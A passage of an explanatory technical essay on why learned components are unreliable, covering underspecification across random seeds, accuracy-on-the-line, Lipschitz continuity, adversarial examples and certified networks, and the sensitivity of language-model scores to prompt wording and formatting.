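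The formal definition starts with the risk of a model *f*, which is its average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer, ℓ is the loss function and E means the average. *F* is the set of all models the network could become with different weights, and *F*\* is the subset whose risk is so close to the lowest possible that developers would treat them as equivalent. The training process is underspecified if it could return many different members of *F*\*. This matters when those models respond differently to inputs from a different source than the training data. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish them, because the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data and they perform almost equally well on it.

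Teney and colleagues also define a degree of underspecification. They take the largest group of models that all fit the data but disagree with one another on nearly all unfamiliar inputs, and divide its volume by the volume of *F*. In practice, they train several models together, pushing each to rely on different features, and count how many still fit the data.

Ordinary distribution shift is a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the labels, so any model trained for the best accuracy on those photos would learn to use it, and every retrained copy would fail on photos without ink. With underspecification, only some copies fail, so developers could in principle pick a good one.

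### An epidemic with two explanations

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with a standard epidemic model that has only two adjustable numbers. One is the transmission rate *β*, and the other is *D*, the average number of days a person stays infectious. In a population of *N* people, of whom *S* are still susceptible and *I* are infected, the number of infected people changes at the rate

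d*I*/d*t* = *β*(*I*/*N*)*S* − *I*/*D*

Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. This difference can be estimated from early case counts, but *β* and *D* can't be estimated separately, so two quite different diseases can produce the same early data.

| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate *β*, per day | 0.35 | 0.75 |
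| Days infectious, *D* | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate, *β* − 1/*D* | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People each case infects at first, *βD* | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of population infected at the peak | 36% | 6% |

In both cases, infections double about every 2.8 days at first. They peak when each infected person infects, on average, exactly one other. If the epidemic starts from a handful of cases, the share of people infected at that moment is

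1 − (1 + ln *βD*) / *βD*

In a city of a million people, this is about 356,000 infections at once for the first disease and 63,000 for the second. The early counts alone give a training program no basis for choosing between the two forecasts. D'Amour and colleagues found that the program's forecast depended on the value of *D* at which its search started. Epidemiologists use other evidence to choose between forecasts, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. With two adjustable numbers, they can see which evidence is missing, but a large network has millions, few of which have a meaning anyone could look up.

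### Fifty copies of one image model

To test for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much larger set of images. They tested every copy on ImageNet, the standard set of labeled photos, then on distorted versions of the same photos and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

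| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The results on pixelated photos show both problems. The average ResNet-50 score fell from 76 to 20 percent because of ordinary distribution shift, which affected every copy. The spread between copies also grew more than twentyfold because of underspecification. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. Accuracy on ordinary photos did not predict which copies would be most accurate on the distorted ones, though it somewhat predicted how the BiT copies would do on ObjectNet.

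Equally accurate models sometimes gave different labels even to ordinary photos. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 differed on 16 percent of those photos and 51 percent of the ObjectNet photos. BiT, the more capable model, was more consistent, with two copies differing on 6 and 25 percent.

These distortions were the most severe in the collection, and nobody would rely on a classifier that is right a fifth of the time. An experiment in the same paper with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina is closer to real use. The team fine-tuned 10 copies from different random starting points and tested them on photos from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of test images (287 against 3,712) does not fully explain the difference. For two of the copies,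 the predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease almost equally well for the four familiar cameras, but the two copies differed considerably for the fifth. A clinic that bought new cameras might therefore have trouble with one copy and not the other.

### Seeds in language and speech models

Language models learn from far more varied data than these classifiers, so different runs might be expected to agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five model sizes. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If two models give token *s* the probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), the difference between them is

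Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

where the sum covers all tokens. The result is zero if the models agree completely.

The models started out alike because each gave every token roughly the same probability. They became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply when they began to use context, even though each was still getting better at prediction. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest hardly did. The models agreed most on common words and function words such as "the." On rare words, they ended up further apart than before training.

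The trend suggests that today's models might agree more closely, but the largest model that Fehlauer and colleagues tested had only 410 million parameters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned an Alibaba model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one version three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on a Greek test. That 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe, so they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one recipe effect of 6.9 points because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

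A single bad run accounts for nearly all of that range, and three runs are too few to measure the spread well. The 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Developers can also easily spot a low score on their own test, so this variation is mostly a different problem from underspecification. Some of the model's behavior hardly varied, including the language it reasoned in and the length of its reasoning.

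*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* more closely matches the ResNet-50 experiment. In it, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, using different random seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they spanned 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest. On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds.

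All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Most of the variation remained when dropout was turned off, which suggests that the order of the examples was largely responsible. The variation was greater after training on 460 hours of audiobooks than on 100 hours of the same kind. It shrank but did not disappear when Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours that included more varied recordings.

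Even when changing the seed makes little difference, it can mislead developers. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), models that differed only in seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 test items. With the developers' original seed, adding training examples seemed to improve the result by 14 items, but with three new seeds, the average results for all training-set sizes were within one item of each other.

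### When another component relies on untested behavior

A retrained model can pass every acceptance test and still break a neighboring component that relied on something the tests did not cover. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked every model to finish with a line in a set format. Their scoring program looked for that line first and searched the rest of the text if it was missing. Two of the Greek models scored 76.2 and 76.4 percent, but one left out the line in 10 percent of its answers and the other in 3 percent. If a company replaced the model that left it out less often with the other one, a program that read only the final line would miss more than three times as many answers, even though the accuracy score had barely changed.

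The pedestrian detector from the discussion of specifications could cause the same kind of trouble. One version might tend to draw boxes that cut off the feet, and the next might tend to cut off the head, even though both score equally well. If engineers had trained the model that receives these boxes on ones without feet, the new version would give it boxes unlike any it had seen.

In these cases, underspecification made an existing connection between components unreliable, but training can also create a connection that nobody planned. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. Hospitals usually run routine blood tests in the morning, and staff order extra ones for patients they are worried about, so the timing and choice of tests contain clues about who is ill. The team trained 15 versions of the model,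 with five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the records to other times of day and removed the blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury.

The predictions became less accurate, and the versions differed more from one another. Two versions of one design that differed only in their random seeds each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. If a hospital used such a model, moving its blood tests to the afternoon could change which patients set off a kidney alarm, even if the model stayed the same. The people who schedule the laboratory's work would have no obvious reason to expect this. In Perrow's terms, this would be an unplanned interaction, and its strength would depend partly on the random seed.

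This is the best evidence in the paper that learned components can create new pathways as well as hide existing ones. But the experiment altered the records artificially and tested the models on their own, not in use in a hospital. It shows how such an accident could begin, but doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

### Hand-written programs that pass the same tests

Two hand-written programs can also pass the same tests and behave differently, like the two versions of the search library in the Hyrum's law example. So can whole programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Conventional software can even vary from one run to the next. In the AWS failure, the outcome depended on which Enactor finished first.

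Engineers replace a whole learned component more often than they replace a whole conventional one. Programmers usually edit part of the existing code, but someone who retrains a network from scratch gets a new member of *F*\* each time. Engineers can record the seed and reuse it, but this makes a run repeatable only if everything else stays the same, and they usually retrain because the data have changed. Keeping the seed also doesn't show whether it was a good one.

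Engineers can sometimes check a new model against a full specification. For example, a retrained ACAS Xu network might match the lookup table as often as its predecessor but make mistakes in different states, and a state-by-state comparison would reveal those differences. Engineers have no such table for classifying retinal photos or detecting pedestrians.

### Accuracy on the line

A stronger objection is that held-out accuracy often predicts accuracy on data from other sources well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted their held-out accuracy against their accuracy on data from another source. After a standard rescaling of the axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. For one reproduction of a well-known image test, the line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite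 photos from later years, the figure was 98.4 percent. In the image tests, older methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as neural networks.

This does not directly contradict the seed experiments, because the line comes from comparing good models with much worse ones, while D'Amour's team compared models of equal accuracy. But a very close fit leaves little room for equally accurate models to differ on the new data. Suppose the models' accuracies on the new data have a standard deviation of 10 points. Ignoring the rescaling, a line that explains 99.7 percent of the variation would typically miss by about half a point. For wildlife photos from new camera locations, the line explained only 53.6 percent of the variation among models trained from scratch, so with the same standard deviation it would typically miss by nearly 7 points.

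Miller and colleagues also found a clear exception. They trained models to find tumors in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital. Among models with 95 percent held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so random seeds were not the only cause.

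Later work found cases where the line slopes downward. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to the tumor images and varied how long they trained the last layer of each network. Models with slightly higher held-out accuracy often did worse at the new hospital. The researchers found some sign of the same trade-off in four of five other datasets. The pattern disappeared when they kept only models trained for the same length of time and plotted all the seeds together, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. According to Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy data and irrelevant features can together be enough to reverse the relationship.

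The choice of test data can also make the relationship look more dependable than it is. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a good overall fit can come from pooling very different examples, and that this fit breaks down within some coherent groups of them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks that show a strong relationship leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. In the bird example, such a benchmark would contain new photos of birds but hardly any of birds in streets.

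Held-out accuracy therefore seems to predict performance after deployment well when the new inputs closely resemble the old ones, but poorly when a shortcut that used to work stops working. Engineers can't tell from the score alone which of these situations they are in.

### Narrowing the set with stress tests

Developers can reduce underspecification by testing for more than average accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check for a behavior that the application needs. A stress test might measure accuracy separately for each group of patients, use images from a new camera, or change a detail of an input that should not affect the answer. Each test removes some models from *F*\*. The remaining models need not be less accurate. A kidney model that the team trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test.

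It is hard to know which tests to write. In another experiment, the team produced 100 versions of the language model BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on one standard test. They differed much more on stress tests involving spelling mistakes, negation or misleading word overlap, and performance on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of performance on the others. Developers therefore need a separate test for each behavior that other components rely on, but, as with Hyrum's law, they may not know what those behaviors are until something breaks.

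A mathematical result in the same paper suggests that no fixed set of tests would be enough. D'Amour's team showed that, for a simplified kind of network, someone who knows a model's random starting weights can find a small change to the inputs that roughly triples its error. The same change hardly affects another model with equal held-out accuracy but different starting weights. The change is a deliberate worst case that ordinary changes in the world would rarely match so exactly.

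## Whether small input changes produce small output changes

Engineers can't test a device on every possible input, so they test some inputs and assume that the device behaves similarly in between. This assumption often fails for conventional software. It should work better for neural networks, because most of them compute continuous functions, whose output never jumps.

### Parnas's argument

David Parnas wrote *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) just after resigning from a panel advising on the computers for a planned US missile shield. He explains that engineers describe most physical devices with continuous functions, so small changes in the inputs cause correspondingly small changes in the outputs. If they keep the parts within their normal range, there should be "no hidden surprises." Software has an enormous number of distinct states, and the functions that describe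 it are not continuous, so a small change in input can cause a large change in output. Parnas thought that no improvement in technology would remove this difference.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). If a hammer works on the smallest and largest nails in a range, we trust it with the sizes in between, but changing a single bit in a program can have drastic consequences. In *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992), he proved that this follows from storing information efficiently. It takes at most 16 flips to turn any pattern of 16 bits into any other. If each flip changed the stored value by at most 1, no two values could be more than 16 apart, and 16 bits could hold only the whole numbers from 0 to 16. Ordinary binary code fits 65,536 values into the same space, but flipping its first bit changes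 the value by 32,768.

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, argue that many everyday programs are continuous. If every number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. The length of the shortest route across a city changes gradually as road lengths change, though the route itself can switch suddenly.

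In other programs, a small input change can produce a large output change. Suppose a program has $10 to spend and picks the most valuable combination of items it can buy. One item costs $6 and is worth $8, and the other costs $4 and is worth $5. The program buys both, for a total value of $13. If the second item's price rises by one cent, the program can afford only one item, so it buys the first and the total value falls to $8. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous, so Parnas was right about whole systems but overgeneralized about their components.

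### Why continuity promises little

Each unit in an ACAS Xu network computes a continuous function, so the network's five scores are continuous too. But a continuous function can be extremely steep. Two such units are enough to compute

max(0, 1,000,000*x*) − max(0, 1,000,000*x* − 1)

which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from zero to one millionth. If a sensor measures *x* to the nearest thousandth, this might as well be a jump. For a language model, continuity promises even less, because nobody can change a word by a thousandth.

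A more useful measure is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input near a given point. For a function *F* and an input *x*, it is the largest value of

‖*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x*′ − *x*‖

for any *x*′ within a chosen distance of *x*. The double bars stand for the size of a change. Near zero, the two-unit function has a constant of a million.

Layers can multiply one another's effects. If each of six layers can double a change, the whole network might multiply it by 64. The true maximum is often much lower, because the changes that one layer stretches most may not be the ones that the next layer stretches most. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that calculating this maximum exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues,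 2026), attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different tokens, have no overall limit on how much they can multiply a change.

Even when a network's scores change gradually with its input, its answer can change abruptly where the two best scores are nearly tied. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, a tiny change in the other aircraft's position could therefore switch the advice, though the lookup table that the networks were designed to replace had the same kind of jumps.

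### A thousand small changes

A simple formula shows how a component can be steady on average and still fragile. Suppose it adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and every input then moves up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically changes by about

0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3

If each input instead moves up where its weight is 1 and down where its weight is −1, nothing cancels, and the output changes by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Random changes would move the output by 2 or more in fewer than one in a billion trials, so a tester who added random noise would almost certainly conclude that the component was stable.

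The ratio of the worst change to a typical one is the square root of the number of inputs. It is about 32 here, but a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is 388. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so the ratio would be 2.2, and random testing would soon find the worst direction.

This formula would be just as fragile if a programmer wrote it by hand, but anyone can tell from its weights which direction of input change is dangerous. In a deep network, that direction usually differs from one input to the next.

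### Adversarial examples and certified networks

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks could misclassify images after changes too slight for people to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. They also found large upper limits on how much each layer could amplify a change. Brau and colleagues recount that Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently found that similar attacks worked on support vector machines, so the weakness isn't unique to deep networks.

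The most common defense is adversarial training, in which a program searches for a damaging change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee protection against untried attacks, and many similar defenses have failed against better attacks.

Certified networks do come with a guarantee. One method builds the network so that its Lipschitz constant *L* has a known limit, usually 1. No change can then alter the answer if its size is below

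(top score − second score) / (√2 × *L*)

If the gap between the scores is 0.5 and *L* is 1, no input change smaller than 0.35 can alter the answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes randomized smoothing as the other leading method. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

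The table shows results for some of the strongest image models. The results come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, has 10.

| Model and test | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy when changes are allowed | Largest change allowed | Evidence |
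|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 79.7% | 62.3% | 4/255 in each color value | Attacks |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 8/255 in each color value | Attacks |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 in total | Proof |
| LipNeXt trained for larger changes, ImageNet | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 in total | Proof |
| LipNeXt with extra data, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 in total | Proof |

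The proofs cover much smaller changes than the attacks make. They apply to changes within a straight-line distance of 36/255 between two images. That distance could mean changing one color value by 36 of its 255 steps, or every value in a 224-by-224 image by less than a tenth of a step. The attacks can change every value by four steps, which makes the distance 43 times as large.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy. The best ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison score 91.0 percent on ImageNet and 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10. Some of their lead over the robust models comes from other differences between the models. Robust ImageNet models scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same or closely related design.

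The usefulness of the proofs depends on how one measures a change. Sliding a photo one pixel to the left can alter thousands of color values without changing what it shows. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) makes the general point that, for both programs and learned models, a small change in raw data may have no effect on the property that matters or may determine it.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models classify images as people do. They used an optimizer to steer an image generator toward pictures that two robust models would classify differently, such as one that the first labeled a lion and the second a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images. The four models used to make the images matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. Part of this was inevitable, because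 when two models disagree about a two-way choice, only one can match the person. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images, which agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent.

### Where the failures are

A failure surface is the boundary between the inputs a component handles correctly and those it does not. Testers of conventional software often know where to look for it, so they try zero, an empty list or the largest number a format can hold. Ariane 5's software failed at such a point, when a value exceeded 32,767, the largest number a 16-bit signed integer can hold.

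*Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search* (Feldt and Dobslaw, 2019) notes that testers have long used boundary value testing but have found it hard to define and automate. It proposes searching for places with a high "program derivative," which is the difference between two outputs divided by the difference between their inputs. This is close to a local Lipschitz constant for code. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021) plots the measure for a program that handles dates in 2021, and the high values mark the limits of the valid days and months. A tester could have listed these limits in advance from the calendar, including the fact that 2021 had no February 29.

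But many conventional bugs are far from any boundary a tester would list. The flight plan that stopped the UK's system contained two places that shared the ordinary code DVL. The AWS failure depended on the timing of two programs. A programmer can also leave a special case anywhere, such as an instruction that runs only for account number 48,213. The program behaves normally for 48,212 and 48,214, so testing nearby numbers would not reveal the special case.

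Networks are in one way easier to test than conventional software. Their scores usually change gradually as the input changes, and the gradient at an input shows which small changes would do the most damage. Attack programs use this gradient to find adversarial changes, which is why Brau and colleagues can describe such changes as taking little computation to find even though people rarely encounter them by chance.

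The bigger difference is that failures in conventional software are usually much easier to describe and remove once someone has found them, though they can be just as hard to find. NATS's engineers could describe the combination of conditions that stopped their software and correct the code for every flight plan that met it. Finding an adversarial version of one photo doesn't give engineers a similar description of the others. Even after adversarial training on ImageNet, Swin-L's accuracy fell by 17 points under attack.

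### Accidents without an attacker

Most components have no attacker choosing their inputs, so the risk of accidents depends on whether neighboring components happen to change a network's inputs in a direction where small changes greatly alter its output. Small random noise seldom does this. Brau and colleagues say that people rarely encounter damaging changes by chance unless the changes are fairly large, like the heavy pixelation that cut the accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 copies.

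Systematic changes are less predictable, because they move many inputs at once in a pattern. Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the earlier formula are the brightness of 500 pairs of neighboring pixels, with a weight of 1 on the first pixel of each pair and −1 on the second. If a new camera makes every pixel 0.01 brighter, the effects cancel and the output stays the same. Now suppose the first pixel in each pair of some image is 0.02 brighter than the second, which adds 10 to the output. A compression program that replaces both pixels with their average changes each pixel by only 0.01 but lowers the output by 10.

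The engineers who chose that compression program might have checked that people couldn't see any difference, and the network might have scored well on uncompressed images. Each component would work as tested, but the combination would fail. This is an unplanned interaction of the kind Perrow described. But this failure requires a network that relies on very fine detail, and engineers who know about the compression can train on compressed images.

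An upstream optimizer is more worrying, because it can find the fragile direction without anyone intending it to. Suppose a program tries to raise the formula's output by moving one input at a time up by 0.01, keeping the change if the output rises and otherwise moving the input down. After 1,000 trials it has found the full change of 10 without access to the weights. Reznik and colleagues also used an optimizer that worked from outputs alone, testing 22 candidates at a time for up to 500 rounds. They were deliberately looking for disagreements, but a planner searching for the route that a learned model rates safest could use the same method, and might choose a route that the model wrongly rates as safe.

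Choosing from a list applies a weaker form of the same pressure. The best of 500 random variations would raise the formula's output by about 1, which is three times the typical change and a tenth of the worst-case change. The captioning system's ranker does roughly this when it picks from 500 sentences.

Optimizers exploit mistakes in conventional software too. If a map lists a road as having zero length, a route planner will send too many drivers down it. Someone will probably notice the traffic, find the entry and correct it. With a learned model, engineers can add the bad route to the training data, but the planner may then find another bad route when it searches the retrained model.

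## How prompt wording and formatting change language-model outputs

Prompt sensitivity means that a language model's output changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. People make many small wording and layout choices without thinking. The prompts below all ask for the same fact.

| Change | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None | Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? A: oxygen, B: carbon dioxide. Answer with the letter. |
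| Numbers for letters | Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? (1) oxygen, (2) carbon dioxide. Answer with the number. |
| New wording | Plants need one of these gases to make sugar. Which is it? A: oxygen, B: carbon dioxide. Give only the letter. |
| New separator | Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? A: oxygen # B: carbon dioxide. Answer with the letter. |
| Typos | Whcih gas do plants absrob to make sugar? A: oxygen, B: carbon dioxide. Answer with the letter. |

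### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure is the spread, a model's accuracy in its best format minus its accuracy in its worst. The spread depends partly on how many formats researchers try. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread is about 3.3 standard deviations for 12 formats and 4.1 for 30.

Per-item consistency is the share of questions on which the model is right in every format or wrong in every format. It can be low even when the spread is zero. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two formats and misses 20 in the first and a different 20 in the second. It scores 80 percent both times, but it gets 40 questions right in only one format, so its per-item consistency is 60 percent. Those changes would affect a program that acts on individual answers.

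Researchers also check whether a new format changes which models come out on top. If *K* models take a test in two formats and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the Spearman rank correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With four models, swapping the top two lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

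### The early findings

Melanie Sclar and colleagues tested prompt formats with their FormatSpread method (2023), varying only details such as capital letters, spacing and separators. Accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that rewording the instructions changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. Cao and colleagues, also in 2024, found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose scores varied slightly more than those of the 7-billion-parameter version. All these models are now several generations old.

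In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got similar results with somewhat newer models by changing a single character. Test prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question, and they tried 30 characters as the separator between examples. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, scores varied with the separator by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. They still varied by 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model.

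GPT-4o had the largest spread, scoring 79 percent when an "@" separated the examples and 33 percent when a question mark did. However, most of that spread came from the question mark and the colon. The other 28 separators gave scores between 61 and 79 percent.

### How scoring can create the effect

A program usually scores these tests, and it may mark a correct answer wrong. One common method is to search the reply for a fixed pattern, such as a single letter. If option B is "carbon dioxide" and the model writes that instead of "B," the program records a mistake.

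A second method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers and records the most probable one, without using a written reply. Suppose the correct answer is B and the model would reply "The answer is B." It might give "The" a probability of 0.97 as the first word, "A" 0.02 and "B" 0.01. The program compares only the letters, so it records A. In a format that leads the model to begin with a bare letter, "B" might get 0.9 and the program would record B, although the model would have chosen B in both formats.

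Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They ran seven models on six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They first scored the replies with the standard methods, then had a language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

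For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model judge, average accuracy was 90 percent and the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings were also more consistent under the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates.

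| Test | Models compared | Standard scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The scoring program for MATH already recognized different ways of writing the same expression, so the judge made almost no difference. This suggests that rule-based scoring is a problem only when the rules are too rigid. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, remained fairly unstable, but its correlation was 0.90 with all seven models included, probably because models of very different ability rarely swap ranks.

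Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each test in all 12 templates. The model was right in some templates and wrong in others for 27 percent of the questions overall, and for 48 percent on GPQA Diamond. Better scoring removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but many individual answers still changed between right and wrong.

The separator study is open to the same criticism. Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o by pattern matching, after finding that the standard pattern misread its replies, and apparently scored the open models by log-likelihood. Some of the lost points may therefore be correct answers that the scoring program failed to recognize. The team also fine-tuned a small Llama model in the ordinary way, and its MMLU score varied by only about 1 point across the 30 separators.

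Log-likelihood scoring can also hide sensitivity. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, Sadrieh found a smaller gap between the best and worst templates with this method than when scoring written answers. A model's written answer can change even if the model still gives the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. Sadrieh scored the written answers by how closely they matched a reference text, which can penalize a correct answer in different words. But in the outputs that Sadrieh inspected by hand, the models answered in the expected form.

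### When the next component is just as rigid

Rigid scoring is a poor test of what a model knows. But it can be a fair test of whether the model will work inside a larger system, because the component that receives the output is often a program that looks for a fixed pattern, as the scoring program does.

In an example from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a prompt described a patient with a long history of smoking and asked for a diagnosis in JSON, a standard data format, with fields named "answer" and "explanation." The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When some of the words in the prompt changed, it gave the same diagnosis but named the first field "My answer is." A doctor would understand this reply, but a program that reads the "answer" field would find nothing there.

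Alkaeed tested five models on 100 medical exam questions per condition. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid replies that broke an instruction rose from about 1 percent with the original prompts to 5 percent with changed vocabulary and 7 percent with changed sentence structure. Most other scores also worsened by only a few points, so the results don't support the paper's claim that models "often break down" when sentences are rearranged. The models were old, and two of them, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are not general-purpose chat models.

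### Results from newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They altered questions from eight standard benchmarks. In a sample they checked, 99.8 percent of the altered questions still contained all the information a reader needed. The table shows accuracy losses in percentage points on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, for four of the eight models. Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change of its type, averaged over the benchmarks.

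| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray quotation marks and line breaks hurt the commercial models' performance much less than Llama 3.1 8B's, but damaged words hurt it nearly as much. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude's average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases.

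Romanou and colleagues also separate the variation in each model's results that comes from some questions being harder than others from the variation that comes from a model answering one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly. Differences between versions accounted for about half the total variation for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because a model can also answer an identical prompt differently from one run to the next.

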